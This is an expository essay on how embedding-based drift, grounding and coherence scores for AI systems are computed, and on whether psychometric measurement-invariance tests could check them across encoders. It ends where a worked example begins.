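# Testing whether embedding-based scores of AI behaviour measure a stable construct

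## How text embeddings are turned into scores of AI behaviour

Embedding-based scores describe how an AI system behaves. They are produced by converting pieces of text into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Researchers and companies use them to check whether a chatbot has drifted from its instructions during a long conversation, whether an answer stays close to the documents it should be based on, and whether a conversation is coherent. The scores are cheap to produce and don't require anyone to read the text.

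A weakness of embedding-based scores is that they depend on the embedding model as well as the text. Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires, where the same score can mean different things in different groups of people, and they check for it with tests of measurement invariance. Researchers could in principle run those tests on AI scores, treating the embedding models as the groups. Whether a score would pass depends a good deal on how it was built.

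### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the text's embedding. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is common in work on AI behaviour, produces 384 numbers for a text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in roughly the same direction.

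Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how far they do:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

To calculate cosine similarity, we multiply the matching numbers in two vectors, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text, and gave "The service was slow" the vector a = (2, 1, 2), "We waited a long time" the vector b = (1, 2, 2), and "The invoice is attached" the vector c = (−2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For a and b, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a and c, they add up to −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and runs from 0 for vectors with the same direction to 2 for opposite ones.

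Embeddings have an advantage over counting shared words here, because a and b share none. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured change by word overlap and acknowledges that this method can flag harmless paraphrase as change.

Encoders rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of 0. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) reports similarities between short machine-written continuations of spoken sentences. Pairs that paraphrased each other averaged 0.861, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.654. The encoder did distinguish the two groups, but a score of 0.654 does not mean that two texts are about two-thirds the same. Unrelated pairs score this high partly because of anisotropy, the crowding of an encoder's embeddings into a narrow cone.

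### The usual formulas

A drift score is a number for how far a system's outputs have moved from a reference point. Write E(x) for the embedding of a text x. The usual score at turn t of a conversation is then

$$\text{drift}_t = 1-\cos\big(E(r),\,E(x_t)\big)$$

where x_t is the system's text at that turn and r is the reference.

The reference can be the system's own first answer. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied language models playing invented people. They asked the model a fixed set of questions about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations before each conversation, repeated the questions as the conversation went on, and measured drift as the distance between the new answers and the first ones. Their definition allows any embedding model as E, and gives OpenAI's as an example. They used the score to test a new way of presenting the conversation history to the model.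 With GPT-4o-mini, the new format cut average drift by 0.042 on the emotion questions and 0.024 on concerns. Both arms of the experiment were scored the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the differences are a few hundredths on a scale whose zero and spread depend on the encoder.

An instruction can also serve as the reference, but a response can follow an instruction without resembling it, as when a model told to answer briefly in French does so. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses examples instead. It measures how similar the current text is to examples of wanted behaviour, subtracts its similarity to examples of mistakes that the user has flagged, and sorts the result into three bands from aligned to deviating. Redesigning the examples raised its accuracy from 0.51, which is roughly chance, to 0.92 on a test set of 100 synthetic prompts. The paper reports that the examples mattered more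 than the encoder. This is some evidence that the choice of encoder is a smaller concern, but the test was small and artificial, and it measured how well the score sorts good cases from bad, not whether a score of 0.3 means the same thing under two encoders.

The remaining common reference is an average. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) averages the embeddings of a conversation's opening turns and measures each later turn's distance from that average. Averaging loses information, and Yang warns in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* that detectors based on averages may perform poorly when the arrangement of a stream's embeddings changes but their average does not.

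A grounding score is a number for how closely an answer matches the source text it should rest on. Its main use is in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and then has a language model answer from them. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses the version

$$1-\max_{d}\,\cos\big(E(\text{answer}),\,E(d)\big)$$

where d runs over the retrieved documents. High values should point to hallucination, meaning content that the documents do not support. The maximum is there because one supporting document is enough. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), on summaries of clinical text, includes a finer version: it cuts both the summary and the source into pieces and gives each piece of the summary its highest similarity to any piece of the source. The difference matters for a long answer with one invented sentence in it. That sentence hardly moves the embedding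 of the whole answer, but on its own it gets its own score.

A coherence score is a number for how well the successive parts of a text or conversation hang together. The simplest is the mean similarity of neighbours. For n sentences or turns with embeddings e₁ to eₙ:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\cos(e_i,\,e_{i+1})$$

Psychiatry used this idea well before chatbots. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), on speech in thought disorder, in which patients lose track of what they are saying, traces the comparison of neighbouring pieces of text to work from 2007. It also compares each sentence with the average of the whole transcript and with a running average of everything said so far. To build sets of scientific questions that read as one conversation, *XDomainBench* (2026) adds a question's highest similarity to any earlier turn, weighted 0.7, to keyword overlap, weighted 0.3.

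Coherence and drift are calculated in nearly the same way, differing only in the reference point. *ConvoDrift* (2026) scored one collection of conversations three ways. Similarity to the previous turn averaged 0.899, similarity to the first response 0.890, and similarity between the last turn and the first 0.852. The paper takes all three as signs that meaning was preserved. This may well be right, but whether 0.852 is high depends on the similarity the same encoder gives for unrelated texts.

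### Choices that the formulas hide

The most obvious choice in computing a score is the encoder, E, but the choice of what counts as one piece of text, x, matters almost as much. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which let language models talk to each other for up to 1,000 rounds, embeds ten rounds at a time. Schessl joins the user's message to the assistant's reply and embeds the pair. A score built from these pairs rises when the user changes the subject, even if the assistant only follows along, so it measures the drift of the conversation and only indirectly that of the AI system.

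Pooling merges several vectors into one. Many encoders compute a vector for each word or part of a word and then average them. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) averaged word vectors this way and used cosine similarity to recognise stories whose sentences were in the right order. The method scored 71.9 with full sentences and 61.6 with "skeletons", which are sentences cut down to their key phrases. Both runs used the same encoder, pooling and similarity measure, so the difference of about ten points came from the choice of input words.

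The choice of reference point can change the conclusion as well as the score. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) followed spoken conversations between people and a language model, and measured distance from both the opening context and a profile of the user. In one condition, the conversation moved steadily away from both references, but over the same later turns the model moved closer to what the user was saying. Reporting only one of these distances would have missed either the divergence or the convergence.

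Most users want a yes-or-no answer, which requires a threshold. Sinha set his to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, using a score that combines three equal parts, one of which is the grounding formula above. With the same encoder and formula, the threshold was 0.474 on one dataset and 0.060 on another, so no single threshold would have worked for both.

Researchers use the term "drift" loosely. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) uses "semantic drift" for the distance between a question and its answer, which doesn't involve change over time. The paper calculates it by combining four distance measures with fixed weights, including 0.4 for cosine distance. One of Schessl's measures, drift_score, has a built-in constant of 0.10, so no conversation can score lower, and zero need not mean the same thing on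 different scales.

### Three scores in use

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduces the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several language-model agents share a task. The index combines twelve components, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Group and weight | Components | Role of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, 0.30 | Similarity of outputs; stability of reasoning steps; calibration of confidence | Similarity of outputs only |
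| Tool use, 0.25 | Which tools; in what order; with what settings | None named |
| Coordination, 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handover; keeping to roles | None named |
| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; human interventions | None named |

The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Output similarity is the cosine similarity, under text-embedding-3-large, of answers given at different times to equivalent inputs. It makes up a third of its group and so a tenth of the index. Rath's control group started with an index of 0.94. From there, a change of encoder could not set off the alarm by itself, because even if measured similarity fell to zero, the index would still be at least 0.84. From 0.76, a fall of a little over 0.1 in measured similarity would set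 off the alarm if it lasted three windows.

Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows, so his results are projections rather than observations of working systems. He says response consistency declined least, and suggests that embeddings are probably less sensitive to subtle shifts than human judges. That may be true, but the simulation only weakly supports it, because response consistency fell by 45% over 500 interactions, almost as much as the 46% lost by the group that fell fastest.

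The weights in such a composite can be fitted to data. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a Goal Drift Index for models that repeatedly revise their own work, and fitted its weights to human judgments of drift on a small calibration set. The semantic part received the largest weight, 0.38, and the alarm threshold came out at 0.44. Fitted weights depend on the scale of the encoder used to fit them, so a team that switched encoders would have to fit them again.

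The Intent Drift Score, from the workshop paper *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, is meant to detect conversations that drift from what the user wanted even though each step looks fine. It combines semantic, structural and temporal signals into one number that moves in only one direction as the conversation grows, whereas a plain cosine drift score falls again if the conversation returns to its starting point. The paper reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings, which is more validation than most drift scores get. Its abstract doesn't name an encoder or give a formula, so it is unclear how much of the semantic signal depends on embeddings.

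IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025) describes a metric computed from embeddings in watsonx.governance, IBM's software for monitoring AI systems. The customer supplies the embeddings and baseline data. The software trains an auto-encoder (a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it) on the baseline embeddings, then computes cosine and Euclidean distances for the model's output. The spread of those distances determines a cut-off, and the metric is the percentage of records beyond it. Customers also set their own alert threshold for each drift metric, as IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations* explains.

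Because this design derives its cut-off from the distances themselves, it is less affected than a fixed threshold by an encoder whose similarities all fall in a narrow band. But the metric detects changes in the data generally, not just changes in the model's behaviour. For retrieval-augmented systems, it combines the embeddings of all the retrieved context into a single vector, so a new batch of documents could register as drift even if the model answered exactly as before.

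### What it would mean for a score to be right

In psychology, a construct is the property that a score is meant to measure. Constructs such as persona drift and groundedness cannot be observed directly. Researchers have only text and the numbers they compute from it.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The standard account treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error, with the error unrelated to T, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

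$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Scoring the same text with different encoders is a better test of whether a score measures a stable construct than scoring it twice with the same encoder, which gives practically the same number each time. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used five encoders to test a grounding ratio that shows whether an answer drew on its source or relied on the question. The scores of individual answers had an average correlation of 0.85 across encoders, and the paper concludes that the ratio measures a property of the text rather than an artefact of one encoder.

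The correlation does not fully support the conclusion. It shows that the encoders rank answers in roughly the same order, but it does not measure differences of scale. With one of the five encoders, grounded answers averaged 1.203 and hallucinated ones 0.856. With another, the averages were 1.142 and 0.921, so the gap was about a third smaller. The five encoders could also agree because they share a fault.

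Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, and a reliable score can lack it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), for example, researchers gave language models programming tasks, altered the wording step by step, and measured how far each model's explanation of its code had moved from the original explanation. Explanations at distances above about 0.30 sounded noticeably different to a human reader. Yet in more than half of the cases at or beyond 0.30, the code still passed the original tests. The score measured changes in the wording of explanations, but a distance of 0.30 or more was wrong more often than right as a sign of changed behaviour.

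Evidence of validity has to come from outside the encoder. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, two other language models rated 200 pairs of passages for similarity of meaning without seeing the embedding distances between them, and the researchers then checked whether the ratings correlated with the distances. Human raters would be better still, since language models may make some of the same mistakes as an encoder.

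A drift score can differ between encoders even when the chatbot's behaviour is the same. Suppose a second encoder adds 4 to every number in the three toy vectors, so that a becomes (6, 5, 6), b becomes (5, 6, 6) and c becomes (2, 6, 5). The similarity of a and b rises from 0.89 to 0.99, and that of a and c from 0 to 0.91. If a is a chatbot's first answer and b and c are two later ones, the later answers' drift scores are 0.11 and 1.00 under the first encoder, and 0.01 and 0.09 under the second. Both encoders give c a higher drift score than b, but an alarm set at 0.10 goes off for both answers with the first encoder and for neither with the second, although the chatbot wrote the same words each time.

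### Semantic invariance is a different property

Much recent work on language models uses the phrase "semantic invariance" to mean that a model's answers stay the same when somebody rewords the question. This is easy to confuse with the invariance of a measurement. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physics problem, which should have the same solution whether it is worded in academic or business language. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's confidence in its answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies it to models' reports about themselves. It found that Claude Opus 4.5's average rating of how unpleasant a task was fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after the model called a tool that did nothing to the task. *Same Question, Different Answers*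 (2026) similarly uses "reliability" to mean a model's consistency under rewording, not the reliability of a measuring instrument.

Models often answer inconsistently when their input is reworded. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models and found that paraphrases and synonym swaps produced inconsistent answers about 20 percentage points more often than changes of presentation, such as reordering and formatting.

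Such experiments change the question but keep the scoring fixed, so they don't test measurement invariance, which requires scoring the same text with different instruments. Their results can still depend on the instrument when embeddings do the scoring. De Zarzà and colleagues, for example, embed each answer with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, take its similarity to a reference solution, and count a model as stable on a problem if rewording the problem changes that similarity by less than 0.05. On this measure, Qwen3-30B-A3B was stable 79.6% of the time and Hermes-4-70B 50.7%. An encoder with a narrower spread of similarities would put more of the changes under 0.05, and both models would look more stable even though their answers were the same.

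## The three levels of measurement invariance and how they are tested

Psychologists have been concerned with measurement invariance since at least the 1930s. *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance* (Sterner, 2025) begins with a 1935 passage by L. L. Thurstone, who held that the weight of each mental ability in a test must stay the same when the test moves from one battery to another. Today researchers mostly apply the idea to groups of people who answer the same questionnaire.

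### The general definition

A measurement is invariant when people with the same level of a construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If X stands for the scores, η for the construct and G for the group, the definition is

$$P(X\mid \eta, G)=P(X\mid \eta)$$

In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) considers this definition too restrictive and too hard to check directly. In practice, researchers test weaker conditions that follow from it.

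Groups can score differently on an invariant measure. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. The two countries' attitudes may well differ even if the questionnaire measuring them is invariant. Without invariance, the countries can get equal scores when their attitudes differ, or different scores when their attitudes are the same.

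### The factor model

The questionnaire in this example has three items. They ask whether immigrants should be welcome, whether they should get support on arrival, and whether the country should encourage them to come. People answer each on a scale from 1 to 7 (say that 7 is full agreement). No single answer is the attitude itself, so each item serves as an indicator, an observed score that is a partial sign of the construct. The factor model describes how the two are connected. For person i in group g, the answer to item p is

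$$y_{ipg}=\nu_{pg}+\lambda_{pg}\,\eta_{ig}+\varepsilon_{ipg}$$

The intercept ν is the answer we expect when the construct is at zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer changes when the construct rises by one unit, and ε is error. If an item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, someone at 1.5 on the construct should answer 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 5.2 on average. The intercepts and loadings have the subscript g because they may differ between groups.

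Researchers never observe η. They observe each group's average answers and the covariances between answers, which show how far two answers rise and fall together. If α is a group's mean on the construct and ψ its variance, and the errors of different items are unrelated, the model implies

$$\text{mean}_{pg}=\nu_{pg}+\lambda_{pg}\,\alpha_g \qquad\qquad \text{cov}_{pq,g}=\lambda_{pg}\,\lambda_{qg}\,\psi_g$$

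In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers choose in advance which indicators reflect which construct, then estimate the parameters that bring the model's implied means and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. Karl Jöreskog extended the method to several groups at once in 1971, and the multi-group version remains the main tool for testing invariance.

### Configural invariance

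Configural invariance requires the same indicators to reflect the same constructs in every group, but the loadings and intercepts can differ. Researchers test it by fitting the model to all the groups together, then checking that the fit is acceptable and that each indicator has a reasonable loading in every group. A common minimum for standardised loadings is 0.3 to 0.4.

Configural invariance fails when an indicator belongs with a different construct in one of the groups. In one country, for example, the item about support on arrival might mostly reflect views on welfare spending, so answers to it would correlate only weakly with answers to the other two items there. If configural invariance holds, the construct has the same structure in each group, but we can't yet compare any numbers between them.

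This first step needs at least four indicators to test a single construct. With only three, each group has three covariances and three loadings to explain them, so the model usually fits perfectly whether or not it is right.

In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) argues that researchers often test the configural model poorly even when they have enough indicators, and recommends using a few of the best indicators rather than many doubtful ones. The later tests only check whether further restrictions make the model fit worse, so passing them means little if the configural model is wrong.

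### Metric invariance

Metric invariance also requires each loading to be the same in every group. Suppose the item about welcoming immigrants has a loading of 1.0 in one country and 0.5 in another. Two people whose attitudes differ by one unit would differ by one point on this item in the first country and by half a point in the second. The item's covariances with the other items would be too small in the second country compared with the covariances among those other items.

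When loadings are equal across groups, we can compare how the construct relates to other variables. For example, we could use covariances or unstandardised regression coefficients to test whether attitudes to immigration fall with age more steeply in Germany than in the United States. This comparison requires that age affect the answers only through the attitude. If older people read one item differently, the comparison can be wrong even though the loadings are equal.

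Equal loadings also let us compare differences within groups. Suppose we survey the same person twice, and the item's intercept does not change in between. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the intercept:

$$y_2-y_1=\lambda\,(\eta_2-\eta_1)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)$$

So we can compare how far attitudes moved in the two countries, even if we can't say which country is more favourable to immigration.

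### Scalar invariance

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If a translator renders "encourage" with a word closer to "urge", people might agree with the translated item one point less than people with the same attitude who read the original. The average of the three items would then be a third of a point lower in that country, although the attitude is the same. When loadings and intercepts are equal, differences in the average reflect differences in the construct, so we can compare means.

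Scalar invariance fails when the items imply different gaps between the groups on the construct. Suppose all three loadings are 1, and the average answers are 4, 4 and 4 in one country and 5, 5 and 4 in the other. The first two items imply that the second country is one unit higher on the construct, and the third implies no difference, so no single value of the second country's construct mean fits all three. The data don't show which items are biased. The attitude may differ by one unit, in which case the third item understates the difference, or it may be the same in both countries, in which case the first two items overstate the difference.

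Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. Most applied studies skip it because it doesn't directly affect comparisons of construct means. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, note that it rarely holds. However, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that the general belief that scalar invariance is enough for comparing group means is only partly true when the indicators have ordered categories instead of continuous values.

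### Testing the levels in sequence

Before fitting a model, researchers have to give the construct a scale, since a construct such as an attitude has no natural unit or zero point. They usually set the unit by fixing the loading of one indicator, the referent, at 1. They can instead fix the construct's variance at 1 in one group or make the loadings average 1. For the zero point, they commonly set the construct's mean to 0 in a reference group.

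They then fit three models. The configural model leaves the loadings and intercepts free, the metric model makes the loadings equal, and the scalar model makes the intercepts equal too. The models are nested, meaning each is a restricted version of the one before, so a later model can't fit the data better than an earlier one. They test whether each added restriction makes the fit much worse.

The older criterion uses chi-square (χ²), a measure of the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the added restrictions are true, χ² should rise from one model to the next by about the number of restrictions added. A much larger rise is evidence against them. But χ² also grows with sample size, so in a large survey even a trivial difference between groups leads to rejection.

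Most researchers therefore look at the Comparative Fit Index (CFI) as well. It compares the model M with a baseline model B in which the indicators are unrelated to each other:

$$\text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2_M-df_M}{\chi^2_B-df_B}$$

Here df is the degrees of freedom, the number of observed means and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. A CFI of 1 means that the model's misfit is no larger than would be expected from chance alone.

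*A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare*, on leadership and job satisfaction in an Italian sample, reports the whole sequence for a comparison of professional groups:

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1191.47 | 440 | 0.921 |
| Metric | 1237.05 | 458 | 0.918 |
| Scalar | 1343.57 | 476 | 0.909 |

Making the loadings equal adds 18 restrictions and raises χ² by 45.58. Making the intercepts equal adds another 18 and raises it by 106.52. With 18 restrictions, any rise above 28.87 is significant at the 5% level, so a chi-square test based on simple subtraction rejects both steps. But the CFI falls by only 0.003 and then 0.009, and the study accepts both. The two criteria disagree because the CFI divides by the baseline model's misfit, which is about 9,500 based on the reported values, so the extra misfit from equal intercepts barely changes it.

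Researchers customarily accept invariance if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. This rule comes from a 2002 simulation by Cheung and Rensvold, who compared 20 measures of fit in a two-group setting. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two other measures, because it did not depend on sample size or model complexity. The 0.01 cut-off is debatable. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated non-invariant data and found that a cut-off of 0.002 performed well. The Italian study would fail at both steps under that cut-off.

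Researchers also use some judgment when they apply the rule. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* compared people with and without a history of common mental disorders on a short questionnaire about recovery. The CFI fell by 0.011 at the scalar step, just past the cut-off, but the paper concluded that scalar invariance was supported because two other measures of fit were well within their limits. This is a reasonable way to use a rule of thumb, but it means that a finding of scalar invariance can depend on the researchers' judgment.

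The cut-off works worst when there are many groups. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of school pupils in dozens of countries, found that changes in CFI normally work well for a few countries but can perform poorly in surveys of this size. Metric invariance usually passes, but the standard for scalar invariance appears to be too strict. Part of the reason is the number of restrictions the scalar step adds, which is (p − 1)(G − 1) for one construct with p indicators in G groups. With six indicators, that is 5 restrictions for two countries and 245 for 50. Each restriction requires exact equality, so small differences that would not matter individually can add up to a rejection.

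### Differences that the tests cannot detect

Klößner and Klopp (2017) show in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables* that a questionnaire can pass the metric test even if its loadings differ between groups, as long as they are proportional. In the covariance formula above, multiplying all of a group's loadings by c and dividing the construct's variance in that group by c² does not change the implied covariances, so no amount of data can distinguish proportional loadings from equal ones.

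They confirmed this with simulated data for two groups of 500 people and six indicators. Every loading in the second group was 4/7 of the loading in the first, which is a large violation. The chi-square test at the 5% level rejected metric invariance in 57 of 1,000 runs. When the loadings were equal, the test rejected metric invariance in 55.

Undetected proportional loadings can badly distort later conclusions. In one version of the simulation, the construct had the same variance in both groups, but a follow-up test wrongly found unequal variances in all 942 runs that passed the metric test. In another version, the second group's variance was three times as large, and the follow-up test detected the difference in only 44 of 946 runs.

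Intercepts have the same weakness. If one group's intercepts are all higher than the other's, each by an amount proportional to its loading, the implied means are the same as if the construct itself were higher in that group. In the example with three loadings of 1, average answers of 5, 5 and 5 in one group and 4, 4 and 4 in the other could mean that the first group has a more favourable attitude or that it tends to answer one point higher. Scalar invariance passes in both cases because the groups differ by the same amount on every item. Invariance tests detect indicators that behave differently from the rest, so they can't distinguish a bias shared in this way from a real difference in the construct. The same would be true if the groups were encoders.

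### Partial invariance and alignment

Full invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which only some indicators have equal parameters. They free the loadings or intercepts that differ most, usually one at a time, and keep the rest equal. A common rule, dating back to work by Barbara Byrne and colleagues in 1989, is that two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. The evidence on this is mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient for comparing means, but also a later, detailed simulation that found it sufficient under various conditions.

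It is harder to identify which indicators are invariant. Klößner and Klopp constructed an example with six indicators and three groups, in which no indicator had the same loading in every group. Changing the construct's unit in the first group made indicator 1 look invariant. Changing it in the second group instead made indicators 2, 3 and 4 look invariant, and changing it in the third made indicators 5 and 6 look invariant. All of these versions fit any data equally well. Researchers can tell from the data which indicators have loadings that stay in proportion to each other across groups, but they need theory or earlier evidence to choose the truly invariant set.

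The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, automates much of this work. It starts from the configural model, which leaves the construct's mean and variance in each group undetermined. The method sets these to the values that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups, without changing the model's fit. Its criterion for similarity favours a solution with many nearly equal parameters and a few large exceptions over one in which all the parameters differ a little. In the example with means of 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 4, this favours treating the third item as the exception.

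Alignment works if most parameters are roughly equal across groups and only a few differ. As a rule of thumb, fewer than 20% should differ, although the method can work even when half do. If a simpler pattern fits as well as the true one, alignment returns the simpler pattern, and when every parameter varies, it can't recover the true values.

A Bayesian method assumes the opposite, that most differences exist but are small. The researcher specifies beforehand that the difference between two loadings is probably near zero, rather than forcing the loadings to be equal. With a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), for example, the researcher expects about 95% of the differences to fall within 0.2 of zero. The choice of variance can affect how countries rank, even among models that fit well.

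### The dispute over whether comparisons need invariance

Many methodologists treat scalar invariance as a condition for comparing means, often citing a 1993 paper by William Meredith. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, consider invariance testing essential to meaningful comparisons. But a review that Leitgöb and colleagues cite found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences check invariance before comparing groups.

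The political scientist Christian Welzel, who studies values across countries, thinks that requiring invariance does more harm than good. In a response that the methodologist Rudnev (2016) published on his website as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objected that scholars reject constructs because their items don't relate to each other in the same way everywhere, even when the constructs have strong and meaningful links to the outcomes they should predict.

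Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much non-invariance arises because scales have fixed end points. On a scale from 1 to 7, the variance of the answers can be as high as 9 if the average is 4, but no higher than about 1.2 if the average is 6.8, because almost everyone must then be near the top. With so little variance, the covariances between items have to be small, and the loadings differ from those in other countries. A country could therefore fail the test because its people feel strongly, even if everyone understood the questions.

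In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues dispute Welzel and his co-authors' argument on both conceptual and statistical grounds. One disagreement is about how the items in a value scale relate to the construct. In a factor model, the construct causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and his co-authors hold that value scales are "formative", meaning that the items together make up the construct, much as income and education make up social status. Formative items need not correlate, so a factor model would be the wrong test for them. Meuleman and his co-authors reply that Welzel's side has not given enough theoretical justification for this view.

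They also object that links to outside variables can't replace invariance, because interpreting those links already assumes that the scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues grant that the narrow use of one statistical tool can mislead, particularly when the data violate its assumptions, but they too reject giving expected correlations priority over invariance tests. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both groups in *Against the Mainstream* and offered a mathematical proof that non-invariance is an artefact of differing group means on closed scales.

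The critics of invariance testing seem right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But their alternative, checking correlations, is weaker. Adding one point to every score in one country leaves all the correlations within that country unchanged, so they can't reveal the error. Bias can even strengthen correlations between countries. For example, if people in richer countries tended to give higher answers regardless of their values, the scale would correlate better with national wealth.

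*The mismeasure of culture* prompted a similar exchange. It argues that invariance testing, which grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes assessments of individuals, rarely suits comparisons between cultures. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for research, but questions whether correlations between country scores and outside indices can settle whether the scores are comparable.

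Some psychometricians go further and deny that comparisons need invariance at all. They argue that two countries can have an average difference even if it varies from item to item, just as a drug can have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. They also argue that dropping or freeing the items that differ changes what the questionnaire measures. With partial invariance, researchers might compare Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another. On this view, researchers should remove an item only if they have a substantive reason to think that the difference is unrelated to the construct.

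This argument is strong when the questionnaire defines what we want to compare, and when differences between items may reflect real differences between the groups. It is much weaker if the differences can only come from the instrument, as when several encoders score the same texts.

*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) also provides evidence, from five experiments, that the tests detect violations of invariance when they should. In the first, people answered questions about free will and about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Treating the two versions as the same questionnaire severely violated invariance. In two others, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of puzzle used in intelligence tests. Their puzzle scores rose above what their other results predicted, and invariance again failed badly. The last two used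 a training programme meant to change people's beliefs about whether ability can grow. Invariance between the treated and untreated groups could be established before the programme but not after it, while the untreated group stayed invariant over time.

These experiments show that the tests can detect large differences in meaning, and the results for the untreated groups suggest that the tests don't find a difference every time. The experiments provide less evidence about the critics' main complaint, which concerns surveys of many countries with small differences and averages near the ends of the scale.

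### Comparing individual scores

All of this concerns comparing groups, but a psychologist assessing one patient, or a company whose alarm checks one conversation at a time, needs to interpret individual scores. Professional guidance sometimes assumes that scalar invariance is enough for this. For example, the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations states in its model for reviewing tests that raw scores have the same meaning across groups when scalar invariance holds.

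Scalar invariance guarantees that two people with the same level of the construct have the same expected score. Sočan proves that people from different groups with the same score can still have different expected levels of the construct. This matters because a practitioner knows the score and wants to infer the level from it.

The reason is measurement error. When a score is partly error, the best estimate of someone's true level lies between the score and the average of the person's group. If the groups have different averages, the same score leads to different estimates. The size of the adjustment depends on the coefficient omega (ω), the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the construct. Call the groups R and F, and set the construct's mean in R to 0. For two people with the same total score S, the expected level of the person from F exceeds that of the person from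 R by

$$\alpha_F(1-\omega_F)+(\omega_F-\omega_R)\,C,\qquad C=\frac{S-\sum\nu}{\sum\lambda}$$

where α_F is the construct's mean in F, and C is the score's distance from R's average, converted to the construct's scale. The difference is zero at every score only if the groups have equal means and equal omegas. Suppose both omegas are 0.8 and group F averages half a standard deviation higher. A person from F then has an expected level 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations above that of a person from R with the same score.

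Sočan illustrates the result with a ten-item resilience questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, that had passed the test of scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher and had an omega of 0.788, against 0.840 for the other group. At a score of 32.8, the two groups had the same expected resilience. At lower scores, more educated people had higher expected resilience than less educated people with the same score. Sočan tentatively treats a gap of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible bias, and the gap exceeded that only at scores of 12 or less.

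In practice the bias is often small, and it would be zero if omega were 1. Sočan advises establishing scalar invariance first, then testing whether the omegas are equal, and then whether the construct means are equal. The means may differ even with the best questionnaire, because of real differences between the groups.

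## Applying invariance tests to encoders

Before running these tests on AI scores, researchers have to decide what counts as a group. They can treat each encoder as a group, have all the encoders score the same conversations, and test whether the choice of encoder matters. Or they can use one encoder, group the conversations by AI system, language or period, and test whether the encoder measures the construct in the same way in each group. A score can have either kind of invariance without the other. A company that wants to replace its encoder needs invariance across encoders, while a researcher who ranks ten chatbots with a single encoder needs invariance across chatbots.

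### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we knew how far each conversation had really drifted, on a scale where 0 means no drift, and two encoders turned drift into scores like this:

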